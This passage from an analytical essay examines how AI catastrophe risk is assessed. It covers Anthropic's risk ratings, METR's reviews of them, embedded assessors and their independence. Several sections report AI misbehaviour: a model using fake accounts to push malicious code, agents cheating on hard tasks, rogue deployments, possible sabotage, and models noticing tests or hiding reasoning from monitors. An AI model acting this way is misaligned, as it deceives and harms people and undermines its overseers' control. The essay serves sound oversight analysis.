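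Thresholds are easier to check than verbal ratings because a company that says in advance what a model must not be able to do can be caught breaking its own rule. This works only if the rule doesn't change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. According to The Next Web, the company changed it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic then reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well pick out a more dangerous capability, but a reader told only that the threshold was not crossed wouldn't know that the models had become more capable and the threshold harder to reach.

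Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research takes judgement. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and the company says its research is significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. thezvi reports that scores on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers rose from 50.3% for Mythos 5 to 62.8% for Model 2. METR was less sure than Anthropic that the models were still below the early warning threshold.

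### How much risk would be too much

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, objects that developers' frameworks don't specify how much risk is acceptable after all safeguards are in place. A framework may require a developer to reduce risk "sufficiently" without defining the word, which leaves the developer to decide what is sufficient, usually when a model is ready and rivals are close behind.

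Anthropic's pilot shows that this was partly a deliberate choice. Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report, not a safety case, to make clear that they weren't claiming to have met a predetermined level of risk. In February, Anthropic went further and judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business let it do beneficial things. It gave neither a number for the risk nor a limit on it, so it's hard to see what finding would have made the company fail this test.

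Developers could reply that a limit of, say, one in a million a year would be false precision when nobody can measure the risk to within a factor of a hundred. That objection is fair for estimates but less so for limits, because a company can decide how much risk it may impose on other people before it knows how to measure that risk. If it then can't show that it is below the limit, that is useful for the public to know.

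### What staff say for themselves

People at AI companies give numbers more freely when they speak for themselves. Amodei, for example, put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was less specific when he told an Oxford audience in May 2026 that AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Nearly everyone in the debate could accept that statement, because it is true even if the chance is one in a billion.

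Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade was a reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to TechSpot. But ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low". Anthropic had used the same word in August, and the internal review of the 2025 pilot, which Hubinger co-wrote, had endorsed "very low".

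Risk can be small today but large over ten years if it is growing. Suppose all the world's AI systems together pose a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction this year, 1 in 1,000 next year, 1% the year after, and 1.5% in each of the next seven years. The total over the decade is about 11%, and this year's systems account for around a thousandth of it. Someone who believed these figures could sign a report calling the present risk very low and still be frightened about the coming decade.

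Researchers rarely show how they reached their personal estimates. But these estimates cover future systems, which worry these researchers most and which Anthropic's risk reports largely leave out. The reports consider later models mainly as something current models might sabotage. The official ratings therefore give an accurate account of what Anthropic thinks of its current models, but almost no idea of how dangerous its staff expect the next few years to be.

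Coxon made a more serious accusation, which a difference in scope can't explain away. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. If they are also more worried about current models than the published ratings suggest, the ratings are misleading. Hubinger's public statements are some evidence against this, but they come from one person. Anthropic could check by asking its engineers for anonymous risk estimates for its current models. Publishing the full range would show whether the engineers disagree with their managers as much as NASA's engineers did.

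## What outside reviewers found when they checked

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, so readers can compare the company's conclusions with an outsider's. In its longer reviews, METR says, for each main claim, whether Anthropic supplied enough information, whether the reasoning holds up, and whether METR agrees. More than once, METR has accepted a conclusion but found the argument for it poor.

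### The pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. METR read the unredacted drafts, a draft critique of them by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to determine that the model was below one of the company's autonomy thresholds. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the report's argument depended on. In its follow-up questions, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

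METR agreed that the risk was very low and found most of the reasoning sound. It only "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three general claims: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR argued that a model might act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without ever writing the goal down where a monitor could read it. It thought this unlikely in Opus 4 and did not change its verdict. Anthropic had also cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as evidence that the model was unreliable at complex work. METR gave this almost no weight, because a model that is easy to trick can still be capable.

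An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had revised its report to deal with many of the issues and had answered others in conversation, though some in the final version were new. The exchange improved the report, but it also left less disagreement visible in the two published documents than there was at the start. In its next two reviews, METR assessed both the original and the revised text and recommended that readers use its review of the original.

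### Weeks without an incident

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages it kept out of the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

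METR was much more critical of the argument this time. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this and wrote that the evidence did not make a convincing case. It objected that models can recognise an artificial test, so good behaviour in one may not carry over to real work. It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees, which METR did not trust to detect dangerous new abilities.

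When METR asked, Anthropic told it privately that an experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also dropped one objection and softened another because of private answers that readers cannot check.

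METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations. A few quiet weeks are decent evidence that a model has no spectacular hidden abilities, but much weaker evidence against sabotage, which may do its damage years later. If a model with dangerous goals had a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in its first month, a quiet month would lower a 1 in 100 probability that the model is dangerous to only about 1 in 125. Anthropic also could not have used this evidence when it decided to release the model.

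### The staff survey

METR's May 2026 review concerned a different danger in Anthropic's February report, that AI would automate research. METR accepted the report's "very low" rating but said it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, this time about how employees used the model. METR objected to the number of people surveyed, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative.

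The miscount is minor, though it should embarrass a company that asks the public to rely on its summary. METR raised a more serious objection to the overall argument, that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research but had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before that. Six months later, this was the main point in dispute.

METR accepted the rating because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. This review was the most critical of Anthropic's argument, but it also gives the most independent support for Anthropic's conclusion, because METR relied far more on Anthropic's material in the other two reviews.

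### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, with very different access for each. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter any conclusions. A reviewer working only from the report can spot faulty reasoning but cannot find evidence the developer overlooked.

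Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models during security tests missed the transcripts that recorded the fourth one. Anthropic staff came across them by accident in August while gathering material to share with METR. Preparing for outside review therefore exposed the gap, even though METR did not find it.

To review the section on automated research, METR read a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, explains Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration. The test requires that AI capabilities be improving at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and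 that AI be a plausible cause of the increase.

Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

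The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Anthropic's sentence was a defensible statement of its best guess, but it didn't tell readers that the company was almost at the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Making that comparison required reading both versions of the report.

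### Rogue deployments at four companies

In all these reviews, METR evaluated Anthropic's answer to a question Anthropic had chosen. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a different plan, which was to assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

A pilot followed in May 2026 with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR assessed whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, in which AI runs without its developer's permission or control. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make one highly robust.

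According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misaligned behaviour. The agents could do tasks that take a person two days or more, and METR's test had few tasks hard enough to measure ability beyond that. They had cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. They scored about 72% on an evaluation of subversion, compared with roughly 90% for a human expert. Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, which may be easier or harder than real ones.

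A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes weaknesses the researcher found, but METR judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit because the monitors would probably also see the models planning to do so. This explanation is more useful than a catch rate alone because it identifies what the safeguard depends on, and it would no longer be reassuring if models learned to plan without leaving a written trace.

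METR excluded one large category from the pilot, indirect undermining of human control. An AI system might weaken people's control over it without running where it shouldn't, and a favourable finding on rogue deployments would not be evidence against this. The pilot therefore does not estimate total catastrophe risk, or even total risk from misalignment.

In March, while working on the pilot, METR had agreed with Anthropic that persistent rogue deployments inside the company contributed little to the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6. The two findings are consistent, because a minimal deployment that staff soon shut down is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, most readers would get quite different impressions from "very low but not negligible" and "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity". METR accepted both descriptions within about three months, and much of the difference between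 them comes from who framed the question.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

On August 12, 2026, METR began its most intensive work so far, an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

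Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR fitted one growth rate to the period before October 2025 and another to the year after it:

| Estimate | Recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
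| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure is awkward, and METR offered two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The acceleration may also be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not extend to messier work. Chan and Huamani report that METR's own staff disagreed about the results.

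METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably helped start it in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. Whether Anthropic has met its threshold then depends on whether AI must account for the entire doubling or only most of it. Cotra read the policy and METR's findings and thought the company had already met it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, published the same week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

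Doubling the rate of progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' speed, and Cotra estimates how much more. Capabilities grow through extra computing power and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute:

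output ∝ √(labour × compute)

With compute unchanged, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at around twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's figure depends heavily on the square root, and a model that gave labour more weight would produce a smaller number.

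Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and he is surprised that they hadn't. Their surprise counts somewhat against the suspicion that a nonprofit worried about AI would find whatever alarmed it most. But outsiders can't retrace the whole argument in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

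### Incidents as evidence

After an incident, an outsider can study what a system did. METR carried out what it calls a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president discussed the incident and wider patterns in the industry before a US Senate subcommittee in September, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). An investigation like this does not produce a probability of catastrophe, but it lets someone outside the company examine the developer's account of a real event, and people who estimate that probability have few others to work from.

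The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provided a comparison that doesn't depend on METR. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had become better at noticing a test. Both had evidence of the same behaviour, but it did not settle this question, which a risk estimate most depends on. If training was the reason, the risk has fallen, but if the models noticed the test, the risk may be just as high as before and harder to measure.

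### Why the verdicts mostly agree

| Subject and date of outside verdict | Anthropic's verdict | Outsider's verdict on the conclusion | Outsider's verdict on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 (METR, October 2025) | Very low, but not completely negligible | Agreed | Mostly sound, with three significant issues |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, March 2026) | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
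| Automated research, February report (METR, May 2026) | Very low | Agreed, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
| Automated research, August report (METR, November 2026) | Risk low, and AI speed-up below a factor of two | Agreed on the risk, but thought the early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Public report understated the acceleration |
| Conduct of Mythos 5 (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) | Most aggressive model tested | Agreed | Disagreed about why newer models did better |

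No outside reviewer in the table rejected any of Anthropic's risk ratings. The simplest explanation is that the ratings were right. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it is hard to see how such a model could have caused a global catastrophe. METR's tests also supported the rating for Opus 4.6. Anyone who thinks these particular models were very dangerous has to explain why METR, which had access to much confidential material and was willing to criticise the company, did not think so.

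A reviewer's agreement is strong evidence for a rating, though, only if the reviewer would have disagreed with a wrong one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of a developer's ratings are right and that the reviewer accepts every right one. If the reviewer would also accept 60% of wrong ratings, its agreement raises the chance that a rating is right from 90% to about 94%. If it would accept only 10% of wrong ratings, the chance rises to about 99%. A reviewer who gets most of the evidence from the developer, and who thinks about AI risk much as the developer's safety staff do, is likely to miss some of the same things. For example, METR accepted Anthropic's list of pathways to catastrophe as adequate in both sabotage reviews, so both reviews would have missed any pathway that neither organization had thought of.

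METR's findings differed most from Anthropic's public account in November, when METR had the most access and was pursuing its own question. We would expect this if limited access had been hiding disagreements, but the subject was also different. People can measure the speed of research, at least roughly, so disagreements about it can surface. If METR had spent eleven weeks on the probability of sabotage, it might still have concluded that the probability was "low".

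Words like "low" also make it easy to agree, because they cover a wide range of probabilities. METR's review of the pilot used "low" in its summary and "very low" later for what seems to be the same verdict. Less than a year later, Anthropic treated a change from one of those ratings to the other as worth reporting. If METR and Anthropic had each written down a number before they talked, readers would know whether they agreed to within a factor of two or a factor of a hundred. Both gave numbers for only one quantity, the acceleration of research, and they disagreed about it even though their central estimates were almost the same.

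Four of the five comparisons in the table are between METR and Anthropic, though METR has also worked with other developers. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release and advised OpenAI on the risk assessment of an open-weight model. The later comparisons with Anthropic partly reuse information from the earlier ones, so the four are closer to one repeated test than to four separate tests. Anthropic also volunteered for these reviews, and a developer that expects a bad review can decline to have one. Anthropic's record with METR is therefore a poor guide to how well a less willing company's estimates would hold up.

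## How independent the outside assessors are

A developer that can decline a review has power over its assessors even if it never pays them. Independence is therefore easier to check as a set of separate questions: who pays the assessor, who chose it, who can end its work, what it may see, who controls what it publishes, and what personal or business ties it has to the company. An assessor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it works inside the company only as long as Anthropic allows.

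The independence of outside assessors has mattered more since September 2026, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge.

### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations. It lists foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

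These rules still allow one indirect link between METR and Anthropic. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has also funded work on extinction risk for many years, so it isn't obvious which way the link would influence METR, if it does at all.

Developers also let METR use their models for free, in amounts that METR calls significant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used this allowance mostly to analyse data during its November assessment of Anthropic. Nobody at METR profits personally from the free use, but METR's other research also relies on it, so a developer that withdrew it would raise the cost of much more than one review.

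Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is much closer to the issuer-pays system in finance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

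Anthropic deserves some credit for pointing out the problem, but doing so doesn't change Accenture's incentives. Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so Anthropic's whole $200 million, even if it all went to Accenture in fees, would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue. Accenture as a whole could offend Anthropic without much financial risk. The managers of Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, probably have much more to lose. Accenture also has to earn back its own billion. It will want a reputation for being easy to work with if developers go on choosing and paying their assessors, but it may do better with a reputation for being strict if governments start paying.

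OpenAI's first embedded assessors include Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

### Who chooses the assessor, and who can end the work

In all these cases the developer chose its own assessor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in evaluators. They need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to be aligned. They also need to be independent of the company, holding no equity in it and not depending on it financially or operationally.

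METR does fairly well by this standard, except that it relies on free use of models. Accenture is less clearly independent. Anthropic pays it directly, and Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that relies on a product for so much of its work would find it awkward to report that the product's maker is dangerous. Anthropic published its criteria in October, a month after appointing Accenture, and Accenture does not seem to fully meet them.

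OpenAI has a say over individuals as well as organisations. Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but OpenAI could also cite confidentiality to reject a researcher who has criticised it in public, and an organisation that wants the work has reason to propose people OpenAI will approve.

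The harshest criticism of METR's position centres on Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objects that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A bank can't remove its supervisors and must obey the regulator behind them, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

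In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR now has far deeper access, but its legal position doesn't seem to have changed much.

If Anthropic suddenly dismissed METR, journalists and politicians would ask what METR had been about to publish. That gives METR some protection against dismissal, but much less against an agreement expiring without renewal, which an outsider would struggle to tell apart from a change of priorities.

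Short pilots create a similar pressure. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and the two organisations intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may well be writing its first report while negotiating access for the broader assessment.

### What the assessor may see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, also wants evaluators inside AI companies because a misaligned model could do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. It adds that the danger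 depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, which tests of the model alone can't reveal.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards meeting this demand. In October it brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Sizov, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"*, 2026, in Ukrainian).

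OpenAI has been more cautious. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. It can also read a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from past runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce has to ask for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

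Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. One useful safeguard is that Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Even if a report is inconclusive rather than favourable, a company can truthfully tell the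 public that outside experts spent four months looking and found no proof of danger. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public, so it can at least correct any false impression this gives.

### Who controls publication

METR's recent work for developers came with different rules on publication:

| METR's work | What METR saw | The developer's power | What METR had to leave out |
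|---|---|---|---|
| Report on rogue deployments at four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, with their raw reasoning, and other non-public evidence | To approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, without editorial control | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | To veto publication | Nothing |
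| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Interviews and extensive internal data | To redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A developer's formal power over a review poorly predicts how much is withheld from the public. Anthropic had its strongest right, a veto, over the review that was published in full, and it removed the most material from the assessment that drew on the most internal data. A reviewer who has spent eleven weeks with a company's internal figures has far more confidential information to reveal than one who has read a single report.

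Redaction was less of an issue a year earlier, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions in the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked.

The October 2026 terms are an improvement on paper. Sizov reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's findings and may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

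The November assessment does not show how well these terms work, because METR began it in August and Anthropic had a broader right over it, covering any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

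Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because faster rivals could make a catastrophe more likely. But METR was investigating how AI speeds up AI research, and nearly any good evidence on that question would interest a competitor. If Anthropic reads the October categories broadly, a future assessment of the same subject could lose just as much.

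Readers mostly have to take the conclusion on trust. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that if evaluators report only an overall verdict after investigating a company, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and a company can more easily get away with engaging a friendly evaluator. Published evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the company. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but did not include the prompts or the code.

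Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a different restriction that may matter more for catastrophe risk. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, the public report will omit the models for which outside scrutiny would be most valuable. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can complain to it about access or redactions. This offers some protection if the committee is willing to act against the company's management.

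### Personal and business ties

Gyges bases much of the case against METR on METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. Under the legal standard for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

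METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and commits to disclosing any conflicts it can't remove. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a tie exists, but not which way it affects the assessment. A friend inside the company might make an assessor too lenient, but might also mention a problem that no formal document would contain.

The accountants' standard would be hard to apply here. Accounting has many qualified auditors who don't know the people they audit, but few people can assess a frontier model's alignment, and many of them have worked together, studied together or lived in the same few neighbourhoods. A developer that wants an assessor from outside this circle may have to choose a company such as Accenture, which has business ties instead.

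Other evaluators have ties of their own. Apollo and OpenAI jointly researched training methods meant to prevent scheming, so part of Apollo's assessment could cover techniques it helped test. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, which might be stricter than a neutral assessor because it hosts many freely available models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

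Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. METR lists 27 technical staff, and it has placed six people at Anthropic while also taking on work at OpenAI. Its November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who called it and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. Being under-resourced weakens independence indirectly, because a team short of time has to rely more on the developer's own summaries.

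The ties have not kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR reported that Anthropic's public account understated how fast its research was accelerating. This counts against Gyges's claim that the plan to embed METR was so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic was free to ignore the finding.

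### The OpenAI dismissals

An embedded assessor learns a lot from talking with staff, so it matters whether staff feel safe talking. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

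The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about which documents may be shared outside it, and a researcher can break that rule while trying to give an assessor a fuller picture. Nobody outside can judge what happened without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules permitted. Whoever was right, an engineer who has heard both accounts and isn't sure what is allowed will probably tell an assessor less. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. Clear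 rules for these discussions could help, if staff believe that following them will protect their jobs.

### Access and dependence

Deeper access gives an assessor better evidence but also more to lose, since the developer might withdraw that access after a critical report. The invented figures used earlier to compare insiders with outsiders illustrate how much dependence on the developer might be worth accepting. In that example, an unbiased outsider had a mean squared error of 0.49 with poor access and 0.25 with fair access. If gaining fair access also made the assessor understate the risk, its mean squared error would still be lower than with poor access unless the bias exceeded √(0.49 − 0.25), or about 0.49 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of three.

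This favours access, but the comparison leaves out whether readers can check the results. An outsider's tests use public products, so a sceptic can repeat them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An embedded assessor's best evidence is usually confidential, so an outsider has little chance of finding out if its estimate is three times too low.

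METR's November report is a reason for some optimism, because METR criticised Anthropic while a METR team was working in the company's offices. But readers can't see the questions an assessor decided not to ask, or the sentences it softened before anyone at the company read them. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and working for several developers reduces the damage any one of them can do by withdrawing access. There are only a handful of frontier developers, though, and each can watch how an assessor treats the others before deciding whether to give it access.

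## Forecasting panels and expert surveys

Members of forecasting panels work mainly from public information, so an AI developer can't punish them by withdrawing access. They also state probabilities, whereas Anthropic and METR usually write "low". But their answers can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. How much to trust an answer depends on who gave it, exactly what they were asked, and how well similar people have predicted AI so far.

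### Finding forecasters and combining their answers

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected experts' predictions for two decades and found that many did little better than simple rules. In a later tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, he and his colleagues had thousands of volunteers forecast world events, scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known, and named roughly the top 2% of volunteers each year superforecasters. Most superforecasters did well again the next year, so luck can't explain their results. However, the questions usually resolved within about a year, so the selection didn't test how well anyone could forecast events in 2100.

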